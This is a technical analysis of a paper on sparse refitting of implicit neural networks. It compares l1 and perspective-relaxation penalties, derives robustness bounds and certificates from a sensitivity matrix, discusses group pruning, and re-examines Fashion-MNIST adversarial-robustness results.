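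This attacker has one budget, c, for all the images together, whereas an FGSM test gives each image its own budget of the same size. To allow a change of one grey level in each of 500 images, c has to be √500/255, or about 0.088. The attacker could instead use all of c on a single image and shift its pixels by 22 grey levels. The worst disturbance follows r, so it alters the images with the largest errors most. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) puts both attackers into one family, in which each sample has its own budget and a limit applies to all the budgets together. Limiting their root mean square gives the Lasso with unsquared error, and limiting the largest one gives adversarial regression, with a continuous range of methods in between.

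Almost any penalty corresponds to an attacker of this type. For example, Xu and colleagues show that limiting the sum of squared disturbances replaces the l1 norm of the weights with the l2 norm. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) notes that one might call the l1 penalty an artefact of the assumed uncertainty. An equivalence shows which disturbance a penalty guards against, but this disturbance may have little in common with the attacks that matter.

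In relaxed SIM, every row of weights is a Lasso problem (with the extra limit on row sums for the hidden units), so its penalty implies a budget c. Let β be the coefficient of the l1 penalty, λ that of the matching term, and ‖r‖₂ the length of the row's residuals. Comparing the conditions for a minimum in the two forms gives c = β/(2λ‖r‖₂), a derivation that is not in the SIM paper. For the 600-image model of the previous section (β = 0.001, λ = 0.1), the illustrative residual of 0.008 per image would make c about 0.026. Spread evenly over the 600 images, this is a quarter of a grey level per pixel. Two other models set both coefficients to 0.01, which would imply a budget 100 times larger for residuals of the same length. The budget is thus a by-product of the fit, and it again treats hidden values and pixels as separate targets.

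### The sensitivity matrix

To find how far a pixel change can really move the scores, one has to follow it through the state equation. El Ghaoui and colleagues do this for any implicit model whose activation never widens the gap between two numbers. Let u be the altered image and u⁰ the original, with states x and x⁰. Taking absolute values entry by entry:

|x − x⁰| = |φ(Ax + Bu) − φ(Ax⁰ + Bu⁰)|

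|x − x⁰| ≤ |A(x − x⁰) + B(u − u⁰)|

|x − x⁰| ≤ |A| |x − x⁰| + |B| |u − u⁰|

The second line uses the property of the activation, and the third separates the terms and removes any cancellation between them. As with the matching residual earlier, moving the state term to the left and multiplying by the inverse preserves the inequality:

|x − x⁰| ≤ (I − |A|)⁻¹ |B| |u − u⁰|

The output equation then adds the path through C and the direct path through D:

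|y − y⁰| ≤ |C| |x − x⁰| + |D| |u − u⁰| ≤ S |u − u⁰|

where S = |C|(I − |A|)⁻¹|B| + |D|

The sensitivity matrix S for the clothing network has ten rows, one per score, and 784 columns, one per pixel. If each pixel changes by at most ε, score i changes by at most ε times the sum of row i. This row sum has the same role as ‖w‖₁ in the bound for a single weighted sum. If the model has no hidden state, S equals |D| and the bound is exact.

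In a layered network, S is the product of the absolute weight matrices of all the layers. Taking absolute values can make S much too large. For example, if two hidden units copy the same pixel and the output subtracts one from the other, the output is always zero, but S is 2.

Still, S seems to identify the pixels that matter. El Ghaoui and colleagues used it to attack a digit classifier with 98% clean accuracy, by giving small random values to the pixels with the largest entries in S. When they altered 1% of the pixels, the attack succeeded 13% of the time, against 27% when they chose the pixels by the gradient at each image. The success rates were 71% for S and 75% for the gradient at 10% of the pixels, and 90% and 87% at 20%. The gradient has to be recomputed for each image, whereas S depends only on the weights. The experiment tested only how S ranks pixels, so it doesn't show how tight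 the bound is.

A looser bound needs only the largest absolute row sum of each matrix, written ‖·‖ here. A per-pixel change of ε alters the entries of Bu by at most ε‖B‖. The loops can multiply this by at most 1/(1 − κ), if κ is the limit on ‖A‖. The output equation multiplies the result by at most ‖C‖ and adds the direct path:

largest change in any score ≤ ε(‖B‖‖C‖/(1 − κ) + ‖D‖)

This bound combines the worst rows of B and C even if no strong path connects them. Rescaling the states also changes the bound, although the predictions stay the same. S does not change, because the scaling factors cancel.

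A model with one state, one input and one output shows how the weights enter. Let a = 0.5, b = 1, c = 2 and d = 0.1. Then S = 2 × 1/(1 − 0.5) + 0.1 = 4.1. Reducing a to 0.2 lowers S to 2.6. The table adds three more models and the largest output change for a budget of 2/255:

| Model | a | b | c | d | Sum of absolute weights | S | Largest output change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 0.032 |
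| Smaller a | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 0.020 |
| Smaller b | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.023 |
| Smaller c | 0.5 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 0.027 |
| Strong loop | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 3.09 | 100.1 | 0.785 |

For positive inputs these changes are exact, because the original model's output is 4.1u. If a were −0.5, S would still be 4.1 because it does not depend on signs, but the output would be only about 1.43u because the negative loop dampens the change.

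### From a bound to a certificate

Suppose a model gives an image its highest score for class k. An attack can lower that score by at most ε times the sum of row k of S, and raise the score of any other class j by at most ε times the sum of row j. If, for every j, the gap between the two scores exceeds the sum of these two changes, no permitted attack can change the predicted class, so the prediction is certified. Running this check on the test images gives the model's certified accuracy.

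For example, suppose the two row sums are 40 and 35 and the gap between the scores is 0.5 (invented figures). If each pixel changes by at most one grey level, the gap can shrink by at most 75/255, about 0.29, so class j cannot overtake. With two grey levels, the bound rises to about 0.59 and the check fails. There may still be no successful attack, because S overestimates the movement.

Treating the gap as a single output gives a tighter check. Its weights are row k minus row j in both C and D. Suppose a state can move by 2ε and enters the two scores with weights 3 and 2. Bounding the scores separately allows the gap to shrink by 6ε + 4ε = 10ε. But both scores move together, so the gap changes by at most (3 − 2) × 2ε = 2ε.

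Computing all ten row sums requires solving only one linear system with 112 unknowns, (I − |A|)s = |B|1, where 1 is a column of ones, and then evaluating |C|s + |D|1. The same ten numbers apply to every image and every budget. Checking the tighter version takes one more row of weights for each pair of classes.

### How much the l1 penalty guarantees

Tsai and colleagues argue that controlling the l1 norm of the weights guarantees robustness to per-pixel changes, and through them to changes bounded in any other norm. Their reasoning is partly sound, because moving a weight towards zero never increases any entry of S, so a penalty on absolute weights generally lowers the bound. However, an l1 solution may enlarge some weights while shrinking others, and the penalty does not account for how much each weight affects S.

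In the table, the three models with a sum of 3.3 have the same l1 penalty, but their S ranges from 2.6 to 3.5. The strong loop has the lowest penalty of all five models and by far the highest S. SIM requires models to match the recorded states, which these five do not, but its penalty would rank their weights in this order.

The penalty also sums the absolute values of all entries in the four matrices, while the guarantee depends only on the row with the largest absolute sum. For example, if the absolute entries of D sum to 100, D adds 100 to the penalty however they are distributed. The direct path can change each score by up to 10ε if they are spread evenly over ten rows, one per score, but it can change a single score by up to 100ε if they are all in that score's row.

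A limit on the total does imply some guarantee. If all the absolute weights sum to T, then ‖B‖ and ‖C‖ together are at most T, and their product is at most T²/4. With κ = 0.99 and a large T, the looser bound is at most 25T²ε. For T = 500, which is also an invented figure, this bound allows a change of one grey level to move a score by up to about 24,500, so the guarantee is valid but useless.

Much of that number comes from the factor of 100 that κ = 0.99 allows. A limit of 0.9 would reduce the factor to 10, and a limit of 0.5 would reduce it to 2. The l1 penalty also applies to A, so the fitted row sums may be well below 0.99, but Tsai and colleagues do not report them.

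A guarantee against per-pixel changes carries over to other norms only at the same budget, as the first section explained, so a guarantee at 2/255 covers l2 changes only up to 0.008. Attacks measured in the l2 norm are usually far larger. The MNIST changes of Szegedy and colleagues, at about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square), have an l2 norm of about 1.7, more than 200 times 0.008. Covering them this way would require a per-pixel guarantee at 1.7, which no useful classifier could have, because that budget would let the attacker replace the picture with any other.

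S can handle these budgets directly. For an l2 budget r, score i moves by at most r times the l2 norm of row i. If the attacker can alter only k pixels, by up to ε each, the bound is ε times the sum of the k largest entries in the row. The l1 penalty is a weaker defence against l2 attacks because a low row sum does not ensure a low l2 norm, as in the earlier example of the score with a single weight of 2.8.

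Tsai and colleagues do not report S or a certified accuracy for any of their models, so their only evidence for the l1 penalty's robustness is the FGSM test.

### Penalties that target the bound

*Implicit Deep Learning* had already proposed penalties that follow from the bounds. El Ghaoui and colleagues call the largest row sum of S a natural penalty for robustness. This sum limits the worst score, but it is not convex in the four matrices together. For example, in a model with a = 0 and d = 0, S is |b| · |c|. The weights b = 2, c = 0 give S = 0, as do b = 0, c = 2, but their average, b = c = 1, gives S = 1.

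Their convex alternative is:

P = (‖B‖² + ‖C‖²)/(2(1 − ‖A‖)) + ‖D‖

The product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares, so P is at least the looser bound with ‖A‖ in place of κ. For the original one-state model, P is 5.1 and S is 4.1. P differs from SIM's penalty mainly in how it treats loops. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.99 increases P from 5.1 to 250.1, but increases the sum of absolute weights only from 3.6 to 4.09. P also depends on the largest row sum in each matrix, not the total.

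With P, the problem would no longer split by row as it does under the l1 penalty, because the largest row sum of B involves all the hidden units. Tsai and colleagues do not compare the two penalties.

El Ghaoui and colleagues also put the bound inside the loss. For squared error, they replace each absolute error |y − ŷ| with |y − ŷ| + σ, where σ is the largest change in the score that S allows. When the model is a single weighted sum, the new loss is exactly the objective of adversarial regression. For deeper models, it is an upper bound on the worst-case loss and, like S, is not convex in all the weights.

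A simple change to SIM would guarantee in advance a limit on how far scores can move, while keeping the problem convex and separable by row. SIM already limits the row sums of A, and it could limit those of B, C and D in the same way. With limits of 0.5 for A, 2 for B, 5 for C and 1 for D, no score could move by more than (2 × 5/0.5 + 1)ε = 21ε, or 0.08 at one grey level. This proposal follows from the looser bound, and neither paper tests it. Relaxed matching would always have a solution under such limits, but tight limits would leave larger residuals, so the new model might reproduce the baseline's answers less well.

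## The perspective relaxation and when it equals the l1 penalty

The direct way to make a refitted network sparse is to minimise its number of non-zero weights, subject to SIM's matching conditions. There are too many combinations of weights to check, so Tsai and colleagues replace the count with a convex penalty called the perspective relaxation. They describe it as a significantly stronger approximation than the l1 penalty, but for weights as small as SIM's, the two penalties seem to differ only by a constant factor.

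### From on/off switches to a convex penalty

Give every weight w a switch t, which is 1 if the model may use the weight and 0 if the weight has to be zero. The number of non-zero weights is then the sum of the switches. Suppose that a weight also costs something for its size:

cost = aw² + bt, where t is 0 or 1, and w = 0 if t = 0

Here a and b are positive coefficients, not entries of the weight matrices. Each used weight w adds aw² + b to the penalty, and unused weights add nothing.

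A relaxation lets t take any value from 0 to 1, and needs a new rule to link t to w. The usual rule is |w| ≤ Gt, where G is a limit on the size of the weight. The penalty is lowest at the smallest permitted t, which is |w|/G, and it then equals aw² + (b/G)|w|. Without the squared term, this plain relaxation is an l1 penalty. Dong, Chen and Linderoth (2015) derive the Lasso this way in *Regularization vs. Relaxation*.

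The perspective relaxation replaces the squared term w² with w²/t, which is larger when the switch t is only partly on. Such a switch can be read as a mixture of two permitted states, with the weight on at some value v for a fraction t of the mixture and off for the rest. The average weight is then w = tv, and the average square is tv² = w²/t. For example, w = 0.5 and t = 0.5 describe an equal mixture of weights 0 and 1, so the squared term is 0.5, compared with 0.25 in the plain relaxation.

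The relaxed cost is therefore:

aw²/t + bt, with t between 0 and 1

The first term is zero if w and t are both zero, and infinite if only t is zero. SIM's penalty is this expression with a = b = 1. *Rank-one Convexification for Sparse Regression* (Atamtürk and Gómez, 2019) explains that the condition w²/t ≤ s describes the smallest convex set containing every permitted combination of a weight, its switch and an upper limit s on its square. No convex relaxation that handles each weight separately can be tighter, unless it also uses a limit on the weight's size.

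Solvers avoid the division by treating s as an extra variable. They minimise as + bt subject to w² ≤ st, which is called a rotated cone constraint. Since (s + t)² − (s − t)² = 4st, the constraint is the same as:

√((2w)² + (s − t)²) ≤ s + t

This limits the length of a vector by a linear expression, a form that commercial solvers for conic problems accept directly.

### When the perspective relaxation is stronger

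A stronger relaxation is one that gives a higher lower bound on the minimum of the original problem. The table compares the costs of a single weight for a = b = 1, with a limit of G = 5 in the plain relaxation:

| Weight | Exact cost | Plain relaxation | Perspective relaxation | Twice the l1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 2 |
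| 2 | 5 | 4.4 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 10 |

The perspective relaxation is much closer to the exact cost for small weights, and equals it for weights of 1 or more. Tsai and colleagues support their claim that this relaxation is stronger by citing a 2006 paper by Frangioni and Gentile and the work of Atamtürk, a co-author of the SIM paper. But the claim depends on assumptions that SIM does not fully meet.

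The perspective relaxation assumes that the original problem includes a squared penalty. Atamtürk and Gómez note that the perspective form can be used only if a, the coefficient of the squares, is positive. If a = 0, the relaxed penalty is just bt, and t can be as close to zero as we like for any weight. SIM's stated goal is to minimise the count alone, so its penalty is a relaxation of a different problem, the count plus the sum of squares. The penalty is not a lower bound on the count, since a weight of 0.75 adds 1.5 to the penalty but only 1 to the count.

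The comparison also depends on how tight the available limit G is. Hazimeh, Mazumder and Saab (2020) prove in *Sparse Regression at Scale* that the perspective relaxation without a limit is at least as strong as the plain one if G is √(b/a) or more and the relaxed solution respects G. If G is at most half of √(b/a), the plain relaxation is at least as strong. For example, with a = b = 1, a weight of 0.25 and a limit of 0.5, the plain relaxation gives a cost of 0.5625 and the perspective relaxation gives 0.5. Combining the two gives 0.625, which is closer to the exact cost of 1.0625. In the paper's experiments, adding a tight limit to the perspective relaxation made an exact search for the best weights more than 90 times faster.

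A stronger relaxation gives a tighter lower bound on the objective, but not necessarily sparser weights. The plain relaxation fixes the coefficient of the l1 penalty at b/G. Someone who only wants a sparse network can choose any coefficient. Tsai and colleagues, for example, tried several values for their l1 models.

### Eliminating the switch

For a given weight, the best switch has a simple formula. The derivative of aw²/t + bt with respect to t is −aw²/t² + b, which is zero at t = |w|√(a/b). If this value is at most 1, inserting it makes both terms equal to √(ab)|w|. If it is above 1, the best permitted switch is t = 1. So the penalty on a weight is:

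2√(ab)|w| if |w| ≤ √(b/a)

aw² + b if |w| > √(b/a)

Both parts equal 2b at the threshold and have the same slope there, so the curve has no kink. With a = b = 1, the penalty is 2|w| when |w| ≤ 1 and w² + 1 when |w| > 1.

Statisticians call this the reverse Huber, or berHu, penalty. The ordinary Huber function, which they use to limit the influence of outliers, is quadratic near zero and linear further out. The berHu penalty instead equals the absolute value for small coefficients and grows quadratically for larger ones (*The BerHu penalty and the grouped effect*, 2012). Dong and colleagues prove that the perspective relaxation of a count of nonzero coefficients plus a squared penalty has exactly this form. They also show that Pilanci, Wainwright and El Ghaoui had already derived the same penalty in a different way.

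The perspective relaxation shrinks large weights more than an l1 penalty with the same slope at zero, because it has a quadratic part. Suppose the error for a single weight is (w − 3)², which is smallest at w = 3. An l1 penalty of 2|w| gives w = 2, while the perspective relaxation with a = b = 1 gives w = 1.5, the same as a ridge penalty of w². If the error is smallest at 1.5 instead, the l1 penalty and the perspective relaxation both give 0.5, and ridge gives 0.75. If it is smallest at 0.8, the l1 penalty and the perspective relaxation both give zero, and ridge gives 0.4.

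### Why the two penalties coincide in SIM

The well-posedness bound keeps the absolute row sums of A at or below 0.99, so every entry of A is below 1 in absolute value. With a = b = 1, the perspective penalty on A is therefore exactly twice the l1 penalty. Hazimeh and colleagues prove more generally that when a limit G on the weights is smaller than √(b/a), the perspective relaxation that includes this limit is an l1 penalty with coefficient aG + b/G. For G = 0.99, the coefficient is 2.0001, so adding the limit would barely change the penalty.

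This leaves B, C and D, where the penalties differ if an entry is above 1. However, SIM's rescaling step appears to rule out such entries too, because it makes the absolute values in every row w⁰ of the baseline's weights sum to less than 1, including rows in the input and output layers.

Write P(w) for the perspective penalty on a whole row, and w for the row that minimises SIM's objective with this penalty. The baseline row has no matching error, so the best row cannot have a higher penalty than the baseline's:

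P(w) ≤ P(w⁰) = 2‖w⁰‖₁ < 2

Also, w² + 1 is never less than 2|w|, because the difference is (|w| − 1)². The perspective penalty on any row is therefore at least twice its l1 norm:

2‖w‖₁ ≤ P(w) < 2

So the best row has an l1 norm below 1, which means every entry is below 1 in magnitude. The same comparison with the baseline shows that the best row under the l1 penalty also has a norm below 1. The two penalties are proportional on all such rows, so the perspective problem has the same solutions as an l1 problem with twice the coefficient. If the matching is exact, the coefficient makes no difference and the two problems are identical.

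This argument does not appear in the SIM paper. It assumes that the baseline has no bias terms and that Tsai and colleagues rescaled it as they describe, by enough to meet the limit of 0.99. Under these assumptions, any difference between their perspective models and their l1 models must come from other settings, such as the coefficients and the number of images. (If several rows are equally good, a solver may also return a different one for each formulation.)

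### A missing term in the printed programs

Tsai and colleagues first write SIM's penalty with both of its terms, M²/t and t. To solve the problem, they rewrite it with extra variables s, so the objective should contain the sum of s plus the sum of t. But the programs they print, one for exact and one for relaxed matching, include only α times the sum of s, where α is a coefficient, and omit the sum of t, which penalizes the switches.

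If a switch has no penalty, the best choice is to turn it fully on (t = 1). The cone constraint is then w² ≤ s, and the penalty becomes a ridge penalty, α times the sum of the squared weights. The slope of this penalty at zero is zero, so a small weight that improves the match even slightly is worth keeping. Ridge therefore produces few exact zeros, apart from weights on pixels that are black in every sampled image and any zeros that the row-sum limit forces in A.

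The code may well have included the term that is missing from the printed formulas. Tsai and colleagues say that α controls the degree of sparsity, but in their exact program α multiplies the entire objective, so it cannot affect the solution. It would have an effect if the objective included the missing penalty on t. The sparsities of the perspective models on 100 and 200 images also match what an l1 penalty would produce, as the section on state matching showed. A ridge penalty could produce such sparsities only if small weights were rounded to zero, and Tsai and colleagues mention no cut-off for rounding.

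The perspective models in the robustness test used α = 0.01. If the code multiplied both terms by α, the penalty was 0.02|w| for weights up to 1. If it multiplied only the squares by α and gave the switches a coefficient of 1, the penalty was 0.2|w| for weights up to 10. In both cases, the perspective models would be l1 models with a larger coefficient than the models labeled l1, which used 0.001 or 0.01.

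### Three penalties on one equation

An example with two weights shows what each penalty would do if the weights could be larger. The weights have to satisfy one matching equation:

3w₁ + 4w₂ = z

The recorded input values are 3 and 4, and z is the value to reproduce. The table gives the best weights under each penalty, with a = b = 1 for the perspective relaxation.

| z | Penalty | w₁ | w₂ | l1 norm | l2 norm |
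|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | l1 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | Perspective | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | Ridge | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 7 | l1 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 7 | Perspective | 0.56 | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.44 |
| 7 | Ridge | 0.84 | 1.12 | 1.96 | 1.4 |
| 20 | l1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | Perspective | 2.4 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 4 |
| 20 | Ridge | 2.4 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 4 |

The l1 penalty always puts all the weight on the second input, which adds more to z per unit of weight. The perspective relaxation does the same until w₂ reaches 4/3, at z = 16/3. Beyond that point, because the penalty on w₂ grows quadratically, increasing w₁ adds less penalty per unit of z than increasing w₂, so w₁ grows while w₂ stays at 4/3. Once w₁ reaches 1, at z = 25/3, both weights are in the quadratic part of the penalty and the solution is the same as for ridge.

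At z = 20, the perspective relaxation gives a less sparse solution than the l1 penalty, even though it is the stronger relaxation. Its solution is also an exact optimum of the original problem it relaxes. Using both weights gives an objective of 2.4² + 3.2² + 2 = 18, while using only w₂ gives 5² + 1 = 26. The extra weight lowers the objective only because the objective includes the squared weights. If it only counted the nonzero weights, the optimal solution would use just one.

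Given these l1 norms, an attacker who can move each input by ε can change the output at z = 20 by 5ε for the l1 solution and by 5.6ε for the other two, which is 12% more. An attacker with an l2 budget of r can change it by 5r for the l1 solution and by 4r for the other two, so the l1 solution is less robust to this attack.

With more inputs, the gap between l1 and ridge can be much wider. Suppose that one pixel has the value 1, the other 783 have the value 0.1, and the output should be 1. The l1 penalty and the perspective relaxation both put a weight of 1 on the bright pixel and 0 on the rest, which gives an l1 norm of 1. Ridge spreads the weight over all the pixels in proportion to their values, which gives an l1 norm of about 9, so a per-pixel attack could move the output about nine times as far. Robustness therefore depends heavily on whether the code included the penalty on the switches.

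### Relaxations that would differ from l1

The coefficients a and b determine where the quadratic part begins. With a = 1 and b = 0.01, for instance, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.1, and many of SIM's weights might exceed it. The penalty would then be closer to ridge, which tends to increase the l1 norm and therefore the exposure to per-pixel attacks. Raising b relative to a makes the penalty equal to l1 over a wider range.

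Dong and colleagues describe another version, which needs no separate squared penalty because it uses the squared terms already in the fitting error. For example, if the error is ½(w − 3)² and a non-zero weight adds a penalty of 0.5, the relaxation can use the error's whole ½w² term. The relaxed penalty, known as the minimax concave penalty, is then |w| − w²/2 for weights up to 1 in magnitude and 0.5 for larger ones. The best weight is exactly 3, whereas an l1 penalty of |w| would shrink it to 2. The minimax concave penalty is not convex on its own, but its sum with the error is.

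With several weights, this works only if we can subtract a separate square for each weight from the error term and the remainder is still convex. Dong and colleagues assume that the data have full rank, which for a row of SIM requires at least 896 images. Even then, there may be little to split off. Atamtürk and Gómez examined seven data sets and found that the share that could be split off ranged from 0% to 26.7%. They propose stronger relaxations that treat several weights jointly and work without a ridge term, but these generally require semidefinite programming, in which the unknowns include a matrix. Tsai and colleagues cite their paper but use only the simple perspective form.

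### Pruning whole groups of weights

The perspective relaxation can also differ from an l1 penalty when one switch controls many weights. *Deep Neural Networks pruning via the Structured Perspective Regularization* (Cacciola, Frangioni and colleagues, 2022) uses such switches to remove entire filters from convolutional networks. Removing a whole filter makes the network faster, whereas scattered zeros save little time because graphics processors handle weights in blocks.

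Their penalty, the Structured Perspective Regularization (SPR), starts from a problem with one on/off switch y per filter. The squared weights have the coefficient α and the switches have 1 − α, and a further coefficient λ multiplies the whole penalty. Relaxing and eliminating the switches, as before, gives a penalty that depends on the l2 norm g of all the weights in the filter:

2√(α(1 − α)) · g if g ≤ √((1 − α)/α)

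αg² + 1 − α if g is larger

This form applies when the limit on individual weights has no effect. (The formula in the 2022 paper omits a factor of α on the squares, which a follow-up paper restores.) Since g combines many weights, the quadratic part can begin while each weight is small. For α = 0.3, it begins at g = 1.53. A filter with 16 input channels and a 3 × 3 pattern for each has 144 weights, and if they are all equal in size, it reaches this threshold when each has a magnitude of only 0.13.

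SPR also uses the limit on the size of each weight, which SIM leaves out. A filter's switch must be at least the ratio of its largest absolute weight to the limit, so one weight that is large compared with the limit raises the penalty. Cacciola and colleagues set a separate limit for each layer, equal to the largest absolute weight in the same layer of a network trained without SPR. They also scale the penalty on each filter by its number of weights, so that removing a larger filter brings a larger gain.

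Training with SPR does not produce exact zeros, so Cacciola and colleagues then treat every weight below 0.0001 as zero and remove a filter if more than 99% of its weights are below this value. They then fine-tune the remaining weights with an ordinary ridge penalty. For one heavily pruned network, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, they removed 52% of the weights of a 20-layer network, and its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.2%.

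Unlike SIM, SPR is part of ordinary network training on labelled data. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, although Cacciola and colleagues describe the training loss as convex. The penalty is a valid relaxation of the switches, but standard training may stop at a local minimum, so the value it reaches is not a guaranteed lower bound on the objective value of the best pruned network.

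Similar group penalties exist in statistics. In *Grouped Variable Selection with Discrete Optimization* (2021), the relaxed penalty on a group is either its l2 norm or a combination of this norm and the reverse Huber penalty, depending on the limit. *Greedy Frank-Wolfe Algorithm for Exemplar Selection* (2018) derives the reverse Huber penalty for selecting representative data points, but uses the looser l2 norm because it leads to sparse updates in the algorithm.

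The 2022 experiments with SPR did not include adversarial attacks. In *Structured Pruning of Neural Networks for Constraints Learning*, Cacciola, Frangioni and Lodi (2023) used SPR to speed up the search for adversarial examples. An exact search represents each hidden ReLU by a binary variable, and the computing time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables. Removing hidden units before the search reduced the time considerably on networks trained on MNIST and allowed some previously unsolved cases to be solved. Pruning made the networks' robustness faster to check, but this does not mean that the pruned networks are harder to fool.

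*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) includes SPR in a survey of pruning methods that draw on combinatorial optimisation. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes SPR as a way to remove whole units during training. It also reports no clear consensus in the literature on whether l1 or ridge penalties work better for pruning.

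## The Fashion-MNIST experiment and what its attack measured

Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, such as coats, shirts and boots. Tsai and colleagues trained the baseline network on it in the usual way and reached a clean accuracy of 80%. They then refitted the baseline twelve times, six with each penalty, on samples of 100 to 2,000 of the 50,000 training images. They tested the new models on test images altered with FGSM at budgets of one and two grey levels (1/255 and 2/255), changing only half of the pixels.

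The table combines the settings and results for both penalties. The coefficients of state matching and output matching were equal in every model, so one column (λ) gives both. The penalty coefficient is α for the perspective relaxation and β for the l1 penalty.

| Penalty | Images | Sparsity | λ | Penalty coefficient | Robust accuracy at 1/255 | Robust accuracy at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
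| Perspective | 700 | 15% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 78.7% | 75.4% |
| Perspective | 500 | 23% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 77.3% | 73.8% |
| Perspective | 400 | 28% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 76.6% | 72.8% |
| Perspective | 300 | 36% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 74.9% | 72.4% |
| Perspective | 200 | 54% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 73.7% | 70.1% |
| Perspective | 100 | 77% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 57.2% | 49.5% |
| l1 | 600 | 20% | 0.1 | 0.001 | 79.6% | 76.2% |
| l1 | 1,000 | 47% | 0.01 | 0.001 | 79.3% | 76.2% |
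| l1 | 500 | 26% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 78.3% | 75.0% |
| l1 | 2,000 | 6% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 77.6% | 74.6% |
| l1 | 900 | 65% | 0.01 | 0.001 | 74.9% | 69.9% |
| l1 | 400 | 76% | 0.01 | 0.001 | 72.3% | 68.4% |

Tsai and colleagues conclude that the l1 models are more robust than the perspective models, and that they remain robust with about 45% fewer weights. They also found the l1 models more robust than the baseline, until the network becomes so sparse that it loses too much capacity. The tables omit the baseline's accuracy under attack, so readers cannot calculate the size of that advantage.

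### Sparsity results without an attack

Most of the paper's experiments were about removing weights. With the perspective relaxation, Tsai and colleagues removed 28% of the weights on Fashion-MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-100 with no loss of clean accuracy. Smaller reductions, of 15% and 10% respectively, raised clean accuracy. The l1 penalty did less well on both data sets. The researchers did not attack the CIFAR-100 models, so all of their evidence on robustness comes from Fashion-MNIST.

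On CIFAR-100 they also compared SIM with published pruning methods. SIM lost 1.0 point of accuracy at 48.1% sparsity, while SPR, the filter-pruning method described in the previous section, lost 2.3 points at 45.9%. But although both methods started from 20-layer networks of the same type, the network's clean accuracy was 75.8% in the SIM paper and 68.55% in the experiments of Cacciola and colleagues. SPR also has to remove whole filters, which is harder than removing single weights.

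Some of the CIFAR-100 figures are hard to reconcile. The comparison lists a loss of 0.2 points of accuracy for SIM at 29.7% sparsity, but the main result is no loss at 41%. Both can be true if accuracy varies by a few tenths of a point between fits. For SSS, an older method that uses an l1 penalty, Tsai and colleagues report a loss of 1.3 points at 14.8% sparsity. Cacciola and colleagues list its accuracy as 69.2% before pruning and 67.1% after, which is a loss of 2.1 points, and correcting the figure would favour SIM.

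The robustness table is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the perspective relaxation is better at removing weights. The l1 model with 47% sparsity classified 79.3% of the attacked images correctly. Its clean accuracy was almost certainly at least that high, so it was within a point of the baseline with nearly half of its weights removed. The perspective model with 36% sparsity classified only 74.9% correctly under the same attack.

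### Comparing models of equal sparsity or equal sample size

Whether the l1 penalty gives higher robust accuracy than the perspective penalty depends on which models one compares. The next table shows the l1 model's robust accuracy minus the perspective model's for six pairs. The first four pairs compare models with similar sparsity, and the last two compare models with the same number of images.

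| l1 model | Perspective model | l1 lead at 1/255 | l1 lead at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% sparse, 400 images | 77% sparse, 100 images | 15.1 points | 18.9 points |
| 47% sparse, 1,000 images | 54% sparse, 200 images | 5.6 points | 6.1 points |
| 26% sparse, 500 images | 28% sparse, 400 images | 1.7 points | 2.2 points |
| 20% sparse, 600 images | 23% sparse, 500 images | 2.3 points | 2.4 points |
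| 26% sparse, 500 images | 23% sparse, 500 images | 1.0 point | 1.2 points |
| 76% sparse, 400 images | 28% sparse, 400 images | −4.3 points | −4.4 points |

At similar sparsity, the l1 model always outperforms the perspective model, but it also had more training images, and its lead is largest where it had four or five times as many. A network refitted to 100 images gets only about ten examples of each class, so a poor result is unsurprising under any penalty. With 500 images each, the l1 model leads by about one point. With 400 each, the perspective model leads by more than four points, but it also kept three times as many weights.

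The comparison most favorable to the l1 penalty is between its 600-image model and the perspective model on 700 images. The l1 model scored 0.9 and 0.8 points higher, even though it had fewer images and was sparser (20% against 15%). But the l1 model on 2,000 images scored 1.1 and 0.8 points lower than the same perspective model, despite having almost three times as many images and more weights.

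### How the number of images determined the sparsity

The limit of about one non-zero weight per image in each row, described in the section on state matching, explains the sparsities of 77% and 54% at 100 and 200 images. With 52,896 baseline weights and 122 rows, a sparsity of 77% leaves about 100 non-zero weights per row, or about one for each of the 100 images.

The table below, which is not in the SIM paper, gives this average for every model. Each number in brackets is the ratio of the penalty coefficient to λ. Only this ratio affects the solution, because multiplying the whole objective by a constant does not change which solution minimizes it.

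| Images | Weights per row, perspective | Weights per row, l1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 (0.1) | |
| 200 | 199 (0.1) | |
| 300 | 277 (0.1) | |
| 400 | 312 (0.1) | 104 (0.1) |
| 500 | 334 (0.1) | 321 (1) |
| 600 | | 347 (0.01) |
| 700 | 369 (0.1) | |
| 900 | | 152 (0.1) |
| 1,000 | | 230 (0.1) |
| 2,000 | | 408 (1) |

Nine of the twelve models lie close to a single curve, which starts at one weight per image and flattens out towards 434, the baseline's average. Nearly exact matching with an l1 penalty would produce roughly this curve. The penalty and its strength made little difference to these nine models, even though the ratio ranged from 0.01 to 1.

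The perspective models follow the same curve as the l1 models on 500, 600 and 2,000 images, which is further evidence that the code did penalise the switches.

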